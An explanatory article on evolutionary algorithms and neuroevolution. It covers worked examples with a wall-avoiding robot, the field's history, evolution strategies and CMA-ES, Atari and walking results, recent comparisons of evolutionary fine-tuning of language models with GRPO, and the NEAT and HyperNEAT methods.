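# Neuroevolution, evolved robots and machines that design their successors

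## How does an evolutionary algorithm design something?

Evolutionary algorithms are search procedures loosely modeled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the low scorers and replaces them by altering and recombining the rest. Researchers have used the method to design robot controllers, robot bodies and the layouts of neural networks, and since 2025 to revise software agents that rewrite their own code. This last use relates to the old idea that machines could design better machines. Neuroevolution, the branch of the field that works on neural networks, is the subject of the book *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

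### The loop

The thing that the algorithm varies is the *genome*, the data that describes a candidate: a list of numbers, say, or a body plan, or the source code of a program. From the genome the computer builds the candidate itself (biologists would say the phenotype), which can actually attempt the task. The *fitness function* is the procedure that gives each candidate its score. It can be a formula, a simulation, or someone with a tape measure standing next to a real robot. One round of scoring and replacement makes a *generation*, and the whole loop runs like this:

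1. Fill the population with genomes, usually random ones.
2. Build each candidate from its genome, run it on the task and record its fitness.
3. Choose parents, with a preference for high scores. This step is *selection*.
4. Make offspring. *Crossover* assembles a new genome from pieces of two parents, and *mutation* changes some value in it at random.
5. Put the offspring in the places of the low scorers and return to step 2, until a candidate scores well enough or the computing budget runs out.

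The textbook's *Introduction* gives typical sizes: the algorithm starts with 100 random sets of network weights, keeps the best 20, and fills the other 80 places with mutated recombinations of those 20. Step 3 can be done in different ways. Keeping a fixed top fraction, as here, is called truncation selection, and according to the chapter *The Basics* it tends to converge quickly but lose some variety. Tournament selection takes the best of a small random group, so a middling genome can still become a parent if the others in its group are weaker.

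Only step 2 depends on the task. The other steps process data without using any information about why one candidate did better than another, so the same loop can design a walking gait or a piece of software, but it needs many tries.

### What the genome builds

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a *weight*), adds up the products together with a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a simple curve, the activation function:

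$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. As *The Basics* explains, the curve lets the network model more complicated relationships. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. For a fixed arrangement of units, the weights and biases determine everything the network does, so a list of them can serve as its genome.

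A robot controller, called a *policy* in much of the literature, is a program that repeatedly turns sensor readings into motor commands while the robot runs. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the textbook, uses a simulated two-legged walker whose controller is a small neural network. At each time step the network takes in 24 numbers, including joint angles, ground contacts and ten distance readings, and puts out four torques, one for each motor. Hardly anyone could write down the right torques for every instant of a walk over rough ground, but a fitness function needs only the distance the walker covered before it fell, which is easy to measure.

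### One generation by hand

Take something much smaller than the walker: a wheeled robot with one distance sensor at the front left and one at the front right. Each sensor reads from 0 (nothing near) to 10 (touching). The controller is a single unit with no bias and no curve,

$$\text{turn} = w_1 L + w_2 R,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the two readings and the turn is in degrees, positive to the right and negative to the left. The genome is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$.

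Each candidate gets two trials. In one, the wall is on the left ($L=8$, $R=2$) and the robot should turn right, while in the other, the wall is on the right ($L=2$, $R=8$) and it should turn left. Fitness is the total number of degrees the robot turns away from the wall over both trials, with turns towards the wall counted as negative. Four random genomes might perform as follows.

| Genome | $(w_1, w_2)$ | Degrees away, wall on left | Degrees away, wall on right | Fitness |
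|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 26 | −14 | 12 |
| B | (−1, −4) | −16 | 34 | 18 |
| C | (1, 0) | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| D | (−2, 2) | −12 | −12 | −24 |

The two best, A and B, are still poor robots. A always turns right and B always turns left, so each one drives into half of the walls. Selection keeps them anyway and discards C and D.

Crossover takes the first weight from A and the second from B to make E = (3, −4). E turns 16 degrees right when the wall is on the left and 26 degrees left when the wall is on the right, for a fitness of 42. Neither parent could turn away from the wall on both sides. This was partly luck, because the opposite cut, with B's first weight and A's second, gives (−1, 1) and a fitness of −12. Mutation fills the last place in the new generation. The program copies B and adds a random amount, here 1.5, to its first weight, which gives F = (0.5, −4) and a fitness of 27.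 No member of the first generation had a weight of 0.5, so crossover alone could not have produced it.

The second generation is A, B, E and F. Average fitness has risen from 3 to 24.75, and E and F will be the next parents.

The toy example also has a flaw. Nothing limits how far the robot turns, so larger weights always score higher. A genome of (60, −60) would score 720, even though its robot would spin through a full circle in each trial and then drive into the wall. It would be better to score the robot's distance from the wall after a short drive.

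### Gradients and rewards

Most neural networks get their weights in another way, by *gradient descent*. The designer writes the network's error $E$ as a smooth function of the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the derivative of that error with respect to every weight, that is, how much the error would rise or fall if the weight went up a little, and each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

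$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The computer repeats this until the error stops falling.

Gradient training would easily beat evolution on the wall-avoiding robot. The fitness in the table is $6w_1 - 6w_2$, so its derivatives are 6 and −6. Since fitness should increase, the recipe now climbs, raising the first weight and lowering the second. One step of size 0.1 takes genome A from (3, 1) to (3.6, 0.4) and its fitness from 12 to 19.2, without a population. The advantage grows with the size of the network, because one backward pass gives a direction for every weight at once, whereas scoring a mutant gives a single number. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* includes a small comparison on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. After 300 epochs, a simple genetic algorithm with 101 candidates got 82.4% of the test images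 right, against 98.9% for gradient training. More refined evolutionary methods reached about 98%. These figures come from single runs, but the order is what one would expect on a task where every image comes with its right answer.

Calculus worked on the toy problem because its score is a known formula. A physical robot's score depends on friction, collisions and motor lag, and there is often no formula to differentiate. Even when there is one, it may not help. If fitness is the number of tests passed, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Gradient descent also can't add a neuron, because a derivative describes the effect of a slight change and a neuron can only be added whole. Evolution can treat inserting a neuron as one more mutation and score the result.

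Evolutionary algorithms can also be used for tasks whose score arrives only at the end, as can *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward. Both approaches learn by trial and error, but they use different information from each trial. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of an agent that makes a bad move in a particular state. A reinforcement learner can learn straight away that the move is bad in that state. An evolutionary algorithm judges the whole policy only after the run ends, so it removes the bad move indirectly, as the policies that contain it die out.

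They also count what there is to search. With $n$ states and $m$ possible actions there are $m^n$ policies. Six states and four actions give 4,096 of them, which is manageable, but a still very small game with 250 states has about $10^{150}$, more than there are particles in the universe. Learning state by state avoids a search over whole policies. (Evolution doesn't enumerate them either, of course, but it does have to find its way among them by whole-policy scores.)

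Reinforcement learning can work from a single win or loss at the end of a game, although *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* says it requires a reward at every time step. The learner must then estimate which earlier actions led to the result, and this *credit assignment* gets harder as the delay grows and the reward gets noisier. Evolution doesn't need this estimate because it uses only the total reward. The choice between the two methods therefore depends a good deal on how informative the rewards are. Reinforcement learning often gets more out of each trial when rewards come at every step, as the chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* notes, but evolution loses less by using only the total when rewards are rare or late.

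Evolution requires many evaluations. Their number is the population size times the number of generations times the number of runs needed for each score. The two-legged walker faced random terrain in each trial, so a weak controller could get through on an easy map. Averaging 16 runs per score fixed this. The final controller averaged over 300 points, the pass mark, while the best one evolved without averaging managed 220 to 230. But every score then took 16 times as many runs. With 100 candidates and 500 generations (round figures, for illustration), that would come to 800,000 runs. At ten seconds each, a single physical robot would need about three months of continuous operation, which is why most of the work happens in simulators. Candidates within a generation don't depend on one another, so thousands of computers can score them in parallel.

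### Where the idea came from

The comparison between evolution and the design of thinking machines is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that the program would need about $10^9$ binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate the job might take sixty people fifty years, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

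Turing proposed building a "child machine", a simple program able to learn, and then educating it. He did not expect the first attempt to produce a good one, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection.

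Turing expected this process to go faster than natural evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter could both judge more quickly and choose the mutations, by tracing a weakness to its cause and thinking of a change that would cure it. The algorithms of the following decades mostly kept the selection but made their mutations at random. If a machine also took over the experimenter's role, the process might become self-reinforcing, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965. Turing also saw a limit to learning from scores alone, since a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of them applied. He had tried to teach a machine this way himself and did not consider the experiment really successful.

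Several groups developed working evolutionary algorithms more or less independently. In Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel shaped physical objects, such as a hinged plate in a wind tunnel, by making random adjustments and keeping those that reduced drag. Their method became the *evolution strategy*, which samples candidates around a current best guess and moves the guess towards those that score well. Its genomes are lists of real numbers, which it varies mainly by mutation, adding a small random amount to each number. The Berlin group also introduced a notation that is still used. In a $(\mu + \lambda)$ scheme, $\mu$ parents make $\lambda$ offspring and the best $\mu$ of the parents and offspring combined survive; in a $(\mu, \lambda)$ scheme, the parents are discarded and only offspring can survive. The robot example above is a (2 + 2) scheme.

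In the United States, also in the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel developed *evolutionary programming*. He evolved finite-state machines, which are tables of rules for moving between a few internal states, and scored them on how well they predicted the next symbol in a sequence. He used mutation but not crossover. John Holland at Michigan developed the *genetic algorithm*, which became widely known in the 1970s. His genomes were typically strings of zeros and ones. Unlike Fogel, he regarded crossover, which could combine good pieces from different parents, as the main source of progress. The textbook's *Introduction* dates the beginning of neuroevolution to the late 1980s. Around the same time, John Koza at Stanford developed *genetic programming*, in which the genome is a computer program structured as a tree, and crossover swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another.

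## Can evolution train a neural network's weights?

In the simplest kind of neuroevolution, the designer fixes the network's layout and the algorithm evolves only the weights. Methods such as NEAT evolve the layout as well. Evolving only the weights has worked for some large networks, though there was good reason to doubt it would, because the algorithm has only one score per candidate to guide it. In 2017 researchers evolved networks with millions of weights, and since 2025 they have used evolution to adjust language models with billions, but those models had already acquired most of their abilities through gradient descent.

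### Mutating every weight at once

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a very simple genetic algorithm. For video games, their program starts with 1,000 random networks and keeps the best 20 as parents. To make a child, it copies a randomly chosen parent and adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002. There is no crossover. The best network goes into the next generation unchanged. Because game scores vary from one play to the next, the program chooses that network by testing each of the top ten 30 more times.

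This algorithm does not record which mutations helped. Even if raising one weight and lowering another improved fitness in each of the last ten generations, mutation is no more likely to make that change in the next one.

### Learning which mutations to make

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, does have such a memory. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier described it in 2001. It draws each candidate $x_i$ from a cloud around a current best guess $m$:

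$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The step size $\sigma$ sets how wide the cloud is. The covariance matrix $C$ has an entry for every pair of weights and sets the cloud's shape, meaning which weights vary most and which tend to change together. The cloud usually starts out round.

After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves $m$ to a weighted average of the better ones. It then mixes the steps that produced them into the matrix:

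$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\, y_i y_i^{\top}$$

Better candidates get a larger $w_i$. A small $c$ keeps one lucky generation from reshaping the whole cloud. The full algorithm also adds a term for the path that $m$ has taken over several generations. For the wall-avoiding robot in the previous section, good genomes have a high first weight and a low second one. A successful step of $(1, -1)$ adds a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1s off it. This stretches the cloud along the line where one weight rises as the other falls, so later mutations mostly land near that line.

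The algorithm adapts the step size $\sigma$ separately. It keeps a running sum of the recent moves of $m$ and compares the sum's length with the length expected from random moves. If the sum is longer, successive moves point in similar directions, so the algorithm increases $\sigma$. If the sum is shorter because the moves keep cancelling, the cloud is probably straddling a peak, so the algorithm reduces $\sigma$.

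CMA-ES is hard to use on large networks because of the size of its covariance matrix, $C$. The matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries for a network with 1,000 weights, and would have eight trillion for one with four million. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that CMA-ES has an excellent record on problems of low to medium dimension, but they wanted to train bigger networks.

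### Estimating a slope from scores

Their evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, gives up the matrix. The cloud stays round and $\sigma$ stays fixed. At each step the program draws $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, with one number for each weight, scores the perturbed networks to get $F_i = F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)$, and updates the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

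Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each perturbation shifts the weights in its own direction, in proportion to its score. Because the perturbations point in all directions, their effects would cancel on average if the scores were equal. Only differences between scores move the weights in a consistent direction.

This sum estimates a gradient, though of a slightly different function from $F$. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score over the cloud, $\mathbb{E}[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)]$, which is a blurred version of the original score. When $\theta$ moves, the score at any given point stays the same and only the probability of sampling that point changes. That probability follows a bell curve, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\theta$ is $\epsilon/\sigma$, whatever $F$ looks like. Hence

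$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big],$$

and the update replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ samples.

Take genome A of the wall-avoiding robot, $\theta = (3, 1)$, whose fitness is $6w_1 - 6w_2 = 12$. Let $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and draw two random vectors along with their opposites. (Salimans and colleagues use such mirrored pairs too, to reduce the noise.)

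| $\epsilon_i$ | Perturbed genome | Score $F_i$ | $F_i\epsilon_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | (3.5, 1.1) | 14.4 | (14.4, 2.88) |
| (−1, −0.2) | (2.5, 0.9) | 9.6 | (−9.6, −1.92) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | (2.8, 1.6) | 7.2 | (−2.88, 8.64) |
| (0.4, −1.2) | (3.2, 0.4) | 16.8 | (6.72, −20.16) |

The last column sums to (8.64, −10.56). Dividing by $n\sigma = 2$ gives an estimated gradient of (4.32, −5.28); the true gradient is (6, −6). The new genome is (3.432, 0.472), with a fitness of 17.76. A step along the true gradient at the same learning rate reached 19.2.

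The blurring helps when the true derivative is no use. Suppose a candidate has one weight and scores 1 if that weight exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 1.5, the derivative is zero. But with $\sigma = 1$, about 31% of the perturbed copies score 1, all of them with $\epsilon$ above 0.5, so the update raises the weight. However, the method favors regions where the average score is high, so it may miss a narrow peak. In a maze test by Such and colleagues, the evolution strategy got stuck near a tight corridor in 8 of 10 runs. They believe this happened because too many of the perturbed copies crashed into the corridor's walls.

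### Why workers exchange only scores

Computers generate random numbers with a deterministic formula, so the same starting number, or *seed*, always yields the same sequence. Salimans and colleagues gave each worker machine the others' seeds. Each worker perturbs the network, runs one episode and broadcasts its score. Every worker then regenerates the others' perturbations $\epsilon_i$ from the seeds and computes the same update. For a network with four million weights, each worker sends one number instead of the four million that distributed gradient training would typically require.

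Such and colleagues also used seeds to store each evolved network, recording the seed of its first ancestor plus one seed for every later mutation. This made the file 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the list of weights. This compression works only for networks that evolved this way.

### Walking and Atari, 2017

Because the machines had to exchange little data, Salimans and colleagues could spread the work across many of them. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, which was comparable to reinforcement learning, and in 10 minutes on 80 machines with a total of 1,440 cores. The method used experience less efficiently on some tasks. To match TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy changes at each step, it needed nearly eight times as much simulated time on a two-legged walker, but less than a third as much on a swimmer.

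They also trained networks to play 51 Atari games from screen images, for about an hour per game on 720 processor cores. The evolution strategy scored higher in 23 games and lower in 28 than the published results for A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that had trained for a day. Some of the losses were large, such as 9.5 points against 551.6 in Breakout. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, but the evolution strategy used a billion frames of play and A3C used 320 million. Without an extra normalization step, the evolution strategy was unreliable, because in some games the randomly perturbed networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen.

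Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train a network with over four million weights to play 13 Atari games. The genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and DQN, the method that had made Atari a standard test, each had the best score on three games, and A3C had the best on the other four. In Frostbite the genetic algorithm scored 4,536 and DQN scored 797, while in Asterix the genetic algorithm scored 1,850 and A3C scored 22,140. A run of the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer with 4 graphics processors (GPUs) and 48 cores, or one hour on 720 cores. DQN took 7 to 10 days to train on a fifth as many frames.

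The genetic algorithm did well partly because of the games themselves. Such and colleagues also tried pure random search, which draws new networks from scratch and keeps the best, and it beat DQN on three of the 13 games. The genetic algorithm outscored random search on every game, so selection helped. On humanoid walking, however, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy to reach a slightly worse result, and the researchers could not explain why.

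### Fine-tuning language models

A language model is a network that predicts text piece by piece. Developers pretrain it on a huge amount of text, then *fine-tune* it by adjusting the weights further for particular tasks. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, is a standard method for tasks with a checkable answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO uses gradients to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

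Before 2025, attempts to fine-tune language models by evolution mostly kept the search small. One group used CMA-ES on only the 325 weights of a final layer. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) perturbed every weight of models with up to eight billion. They used nearly the same update as Salimans and colleagues (2017), but a population of only 30. By their count, the 2017 work had used 10,000 on far smaller networks. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models with the same number of training evaluations. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5% at best.

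Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with the same evolution code and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight pairings of model and task. Two of the models appear in both papers, with these Countdown accuracies in percent (for Qiu and colleagues, the better of two GRPO settings):

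| Model | Evolution, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the two evolution results are nearly the same, but the second GRPO result is more than double the first. Much of evolution's original lead probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. A third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), used the newer Qwen3-4B on four tasks. After 300 steps, evolution led on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods seem roughly equal on a single task.

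### Why thirty samples can be enough

That result seems odd, because thirty random directions in a space of four billion dimensions are all nearly at right angles to the gradient. By the formula Hoy and colleagues derive for a locally straight slope, at most about eight billionths of a step's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest is noise. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats this as a defect and searches only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the error.

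But noise does harm only under certain conditions. To second order, a step $\delta$ changes the score by

$$g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ describes the curvature. In the first term the noise averages out to zero. In the second it lowers the score only along directions in which the landscape curves downwards, and if nearly all directions are flat, nearly all of the noise is free. A larger population shrinks the noise, but once its cost is small there is little left to gain. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that the improvement per step levels off at a population of about 30.

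Salimans and colleagues had made the related point in 2017 that feeding a network every input twice gives it more weights to set but doesn't make the problem harder. The difficulty depends on how many directions in weight space affect the score, and for a pretrained model learning one more task that number appears to be small. Hoy and colleagues found direct signs of this when they blended the weights of their evolved model with those of the GRPO model in various proportions. Accuracy didn't collapse at any blend they tried, although the two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles.

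Even a population of 30 may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with a population of two on models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights after they stopped rescaling the scores, though they don't claim that two is enough in general. The usual rescaling gives each generation's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two candidates, this turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a chance difference moves the weights as far as a real improvement.

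### Drift and forgetting

Noise still moves the weights in a random walk along flat directions. Hoy and colleagues give the expected squared distance from the start as $\alpha^2 T d/N$, for $T$ steps, $d$ weights and a population of $N$. Their settings were $\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $d \approx 4\times10^9$ and $N = 30$, which gives a distance of about 87. They measured a distance of 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO.

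Weight changes that don't affect a model's Countdown accuracy can still affect its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues used evolution to train a model on Countdown and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, a set of commonsense sentence completions. Countdown accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO it held steady. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row and found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. But scores on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The worst result came from a single run with a Llama model, whose Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as it learned three further tasks with evolution, but rose slightly with GRPO.

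Stopping early reduces forgetting. In the four-task sequence, 300 steps per task badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, while 100 did much less harm. How far the weights move may not explain forgetting by itself, since *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports large drift without catastrophic forgetting. It also finds that a small share of the weights carries the larger changes, and that ignoring changes to the rest mostly preserves performance on the task. One could perhaps discard most of the random walk after training.

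### Where backpropagation is cheaper

Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode. An exact gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward runs of the network, and evaluating a population of 30 takes as much as computing ten exact gradients on the same data. When every example comes with its right answer, as in pretraining, where the next piece of text is always known, evolution uses that computation less efficiently because the ten gradients contain far more information. Evolution has a smaller disadvantage in fine-tuning on a final score, because GRPO can't differentiate the score either and also has to generate many answers before each update.

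Evolution saves memory because, unlike backpropagation, it doesn't have to store the intermediate results of the forward run. But every candidate needs its own full-sized perturbation, which takes a lot of memory when the population is large. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, address this with EGGROLL, a method that builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from two thin matrices, $E = AB^{\top}/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is their width and can be as low as 1. At a width of 1, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All candidates share the compute-heavy multiplication by the unperturbed weights, and each adds only a correction that takes little compute. With large populations, this made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster. The sum of many such perturbations is no longer thin,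 so the update can still change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise, under a locally linear approximation.

Sarkar and colleagues used this speed to pretrain a small language model from scratch, scoring up to 1,048,576 candidates for every update. The network computes entirely in 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient training awkward. It reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a conventional network trained by backpropagation. Because the two networks had different designs and the gradient method was a basic one, the result shows that evolution can pretrain a model of this kind, but not which training method is better. They also found that pretraining needed the large populations, and that the handful of samples that is enough for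 fine-tuning was too few.

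## Can evolution design a network's structure and learning rule?

The fine-tuning and pretraining experiments above evolved the weights of networks whose layout people had chosen. When the layout evolves too, crossover faces a problem that arises even between two networks of the same shape. Hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs, feed their results into sums, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights therefore changes the genome but not what the network does. If one parent's genome has its hidden units in the order [A, B, C] and the other's has the same units in the order [C, B, A], crossover can produce [C, B, C], which has lost A. This is the *competing conventions* problem. Stanley and Miikkulainen explain in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002) that a network with $n$ hidden units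 can have $n!$ equivalent orderings, which is about 3.6 million for ten units.

Crossover is even harder when the two networks have different layouts. Their genomes may have different lengths, and the fifth entry in one may describe a connection that the other network doesn't have. Some researchers in the 1990s gave up on crossover for this reason.

### Lining up genes by their history

NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, matches genes by number instead of comparing the shapes of the networks. Its genome is a list of genes, each describing one connection: the units at either end, the weight, whether the connection is switched on, and an *innovation number*. When a mutation adds a connection, the program gives it the next free number. If two networks gain the same connection in the same generation, both copies get the same number. Offspring inherit these numbers unchanged,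 so two genes with the same number represent the same connection, and crossover can line them up even if the rest of the networks differ.

Mutation can change weights, join two unconnected units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before.

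The wall-avoiding robot with weights (3, −4) has two connections, numbered 1 and 2. A mutation inserts a unit H into connection 1, which creates connections 3 and 4. Later, one descendant, X, gains a connection from the right sensor to H, and another, Y, gains a feedback connection from the output to H.

| Number | Connection | Weight in X | Weight in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left sensor → turn | 3.0 (off) | 3.0 (off) |
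| 2 | right sensor → turn | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | left sensor → H | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | H → turn | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | right sensor → H | −0.5 | none |
| 6 | turn → H | none | 0.8 |

Genes 1 to 4 match, and a child takes each of them from X or Y at random. Gene 5 is *disjoint* because it has no match but its number falls within the range of Y's numbers. Gene 6 is *excess* because it comes after X's last number. A child takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent, so if X scores higher, the child gets gene 5 and not gene 6. If the parents score equally, the child inherits unmatched genes at random and may get both.

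The alignment also gives a distance between two genomes:

$$\delta = \frac{c_1E}{N} + \frac{c_2D}{N} + c_3\overline{W}$$

$E$ and $D$ are the numbers of excess and disjoint genes, and $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference over the matching genes. $N$ is the number of genes in the larger genome, but the experimenter can set it to 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. Stanley and Miikkulainen used $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_3 = 0.4$ in most of their experiments. The matching weights of X and Y differ by 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which averages 0.5, so $\delta = 1 + 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 2.2$.

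### Protecting new structure

NEAT uses this distance to divide the population into species. It puts each new genome in the first species whose representative is within a threshold distance, usually 3.0. If none is close enough, the genome starts a new species.

The division into species matters because new structure usually lowers fitness at first. A new connection starts with a random weight, and evolution needs several generations to find a good weight. If the network had to compete with the whole population, it would probably disappear before then. NEAT therefore divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, and gives each species a share of the next generation in proportion to the sum of these adjusted scores. Suppose an established species has 100 networks with an average fitness of 20, and a new one has 5 networks with an average of 16. The adjusted scores sum to 20 and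 16, so of 105 places in the next generation, the old species gets about 58 and the new one about 47. This gives the new species room to improve even though its networks are less fit on average. A species that hasn't improved for 15 generations can't reproduce.

NEAT also starts with small networks, in which every input connects directly to every output and there are no hidden units. Earlier methods mostly started from random layouts, which contain many units that have not been shown to help but whose weights the algorithm must still set. NEAT adds structure gradually and keeps the additions that selection favors, so it searches over fewer weights at each stage.

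### Balancing two poles

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart carrying two hinged poles, one ten times as long as the other. The network pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds and must keep both poles up for 30 simulated minutes without letting the cart run off the track. When the network received the positions and velocities of the cart and poles, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average. The best fixed-layout method, Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), needed 3,800, which is not a significant difference. NEAT's networks were smaller, with at most 4 hidden units, while ESP's had 10.

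The task is harder without the velocities, because the network has to work out from successive positions how fast things are moving. On this version, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations, ESP needed 169,466, and an earlier method that also evolved structure needed 840,000. When ESP gets stuck, it restarts with a different number of hidden units. It did this about four times per solution, while NEAT never had to restart. Apart from the restarts, the two methods were about equally fast. Evolving structure helped here by keeping the search from getting stuck, probably because different species were trying different layouts at the same time.

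One evolved solution had a single hidden unit with a connection to itself. The unit detected whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other, which let the network control the cart without computing the velocity of either pole.

To find out which parts of NEAT mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the easier version of the task. The averages exclude runs that failed to find a solution within 1,000 generations.

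| Version | Evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout with 10 hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting layouts | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting layouts | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0 |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 |

Crossover mattered least, even though it was the reason for lining up the genes. Starting small mattered far more. The effect of species is harder to read from the table, because without species no new structure would have survived from a minimal start, so the researchers had to use random starting layouts as well. That version is best compared with the next row, which has species but also starts from random layouts. The number of evaluations is similar, but the failure rate falls from 25% to 5%, or from 5 failures to 1 with 20 runs of each version.

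### Encoding a pattern instead of a list

NEAT's genome has one gene per connection, which is awkward for large networks with repeated structure. In checkers, for example, a piece can threaten its diagonal neighbor anywhere on the board, but if the network has separate genes for each square, evolution has to find this pattern again for every square.

An *indirect encoding* lets the genome hold a rule for generating the connections. HyperNEAT, an extension of NEAT, uses a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) for this. The experimenter gives every unit of the large network a position in space. For each possible connection, the program feeds the positions of the two ends into the CPPN and takes its output as the weight:

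$$w = \text{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

NEAT evolves the CPPN. Its units can apply functions that tend to produce useful patterns, such as sine waves, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetric. *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gauci and Stanley, 2010) gives an example in which the weight from a unit at (0, 0) to a unit at $(x_2, y_2)$ is a bell curve of $x_2$, minus $y_2$. If the bell curve is $e^{-x_2^2}$, the weight is $e^{-x_2^2} - y_2$, and the connections to units at (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5) both get a weight of 0.87. This single function produces left-right symmetry for any number of units. The same kind of network can also lay out the material of a robot's body.

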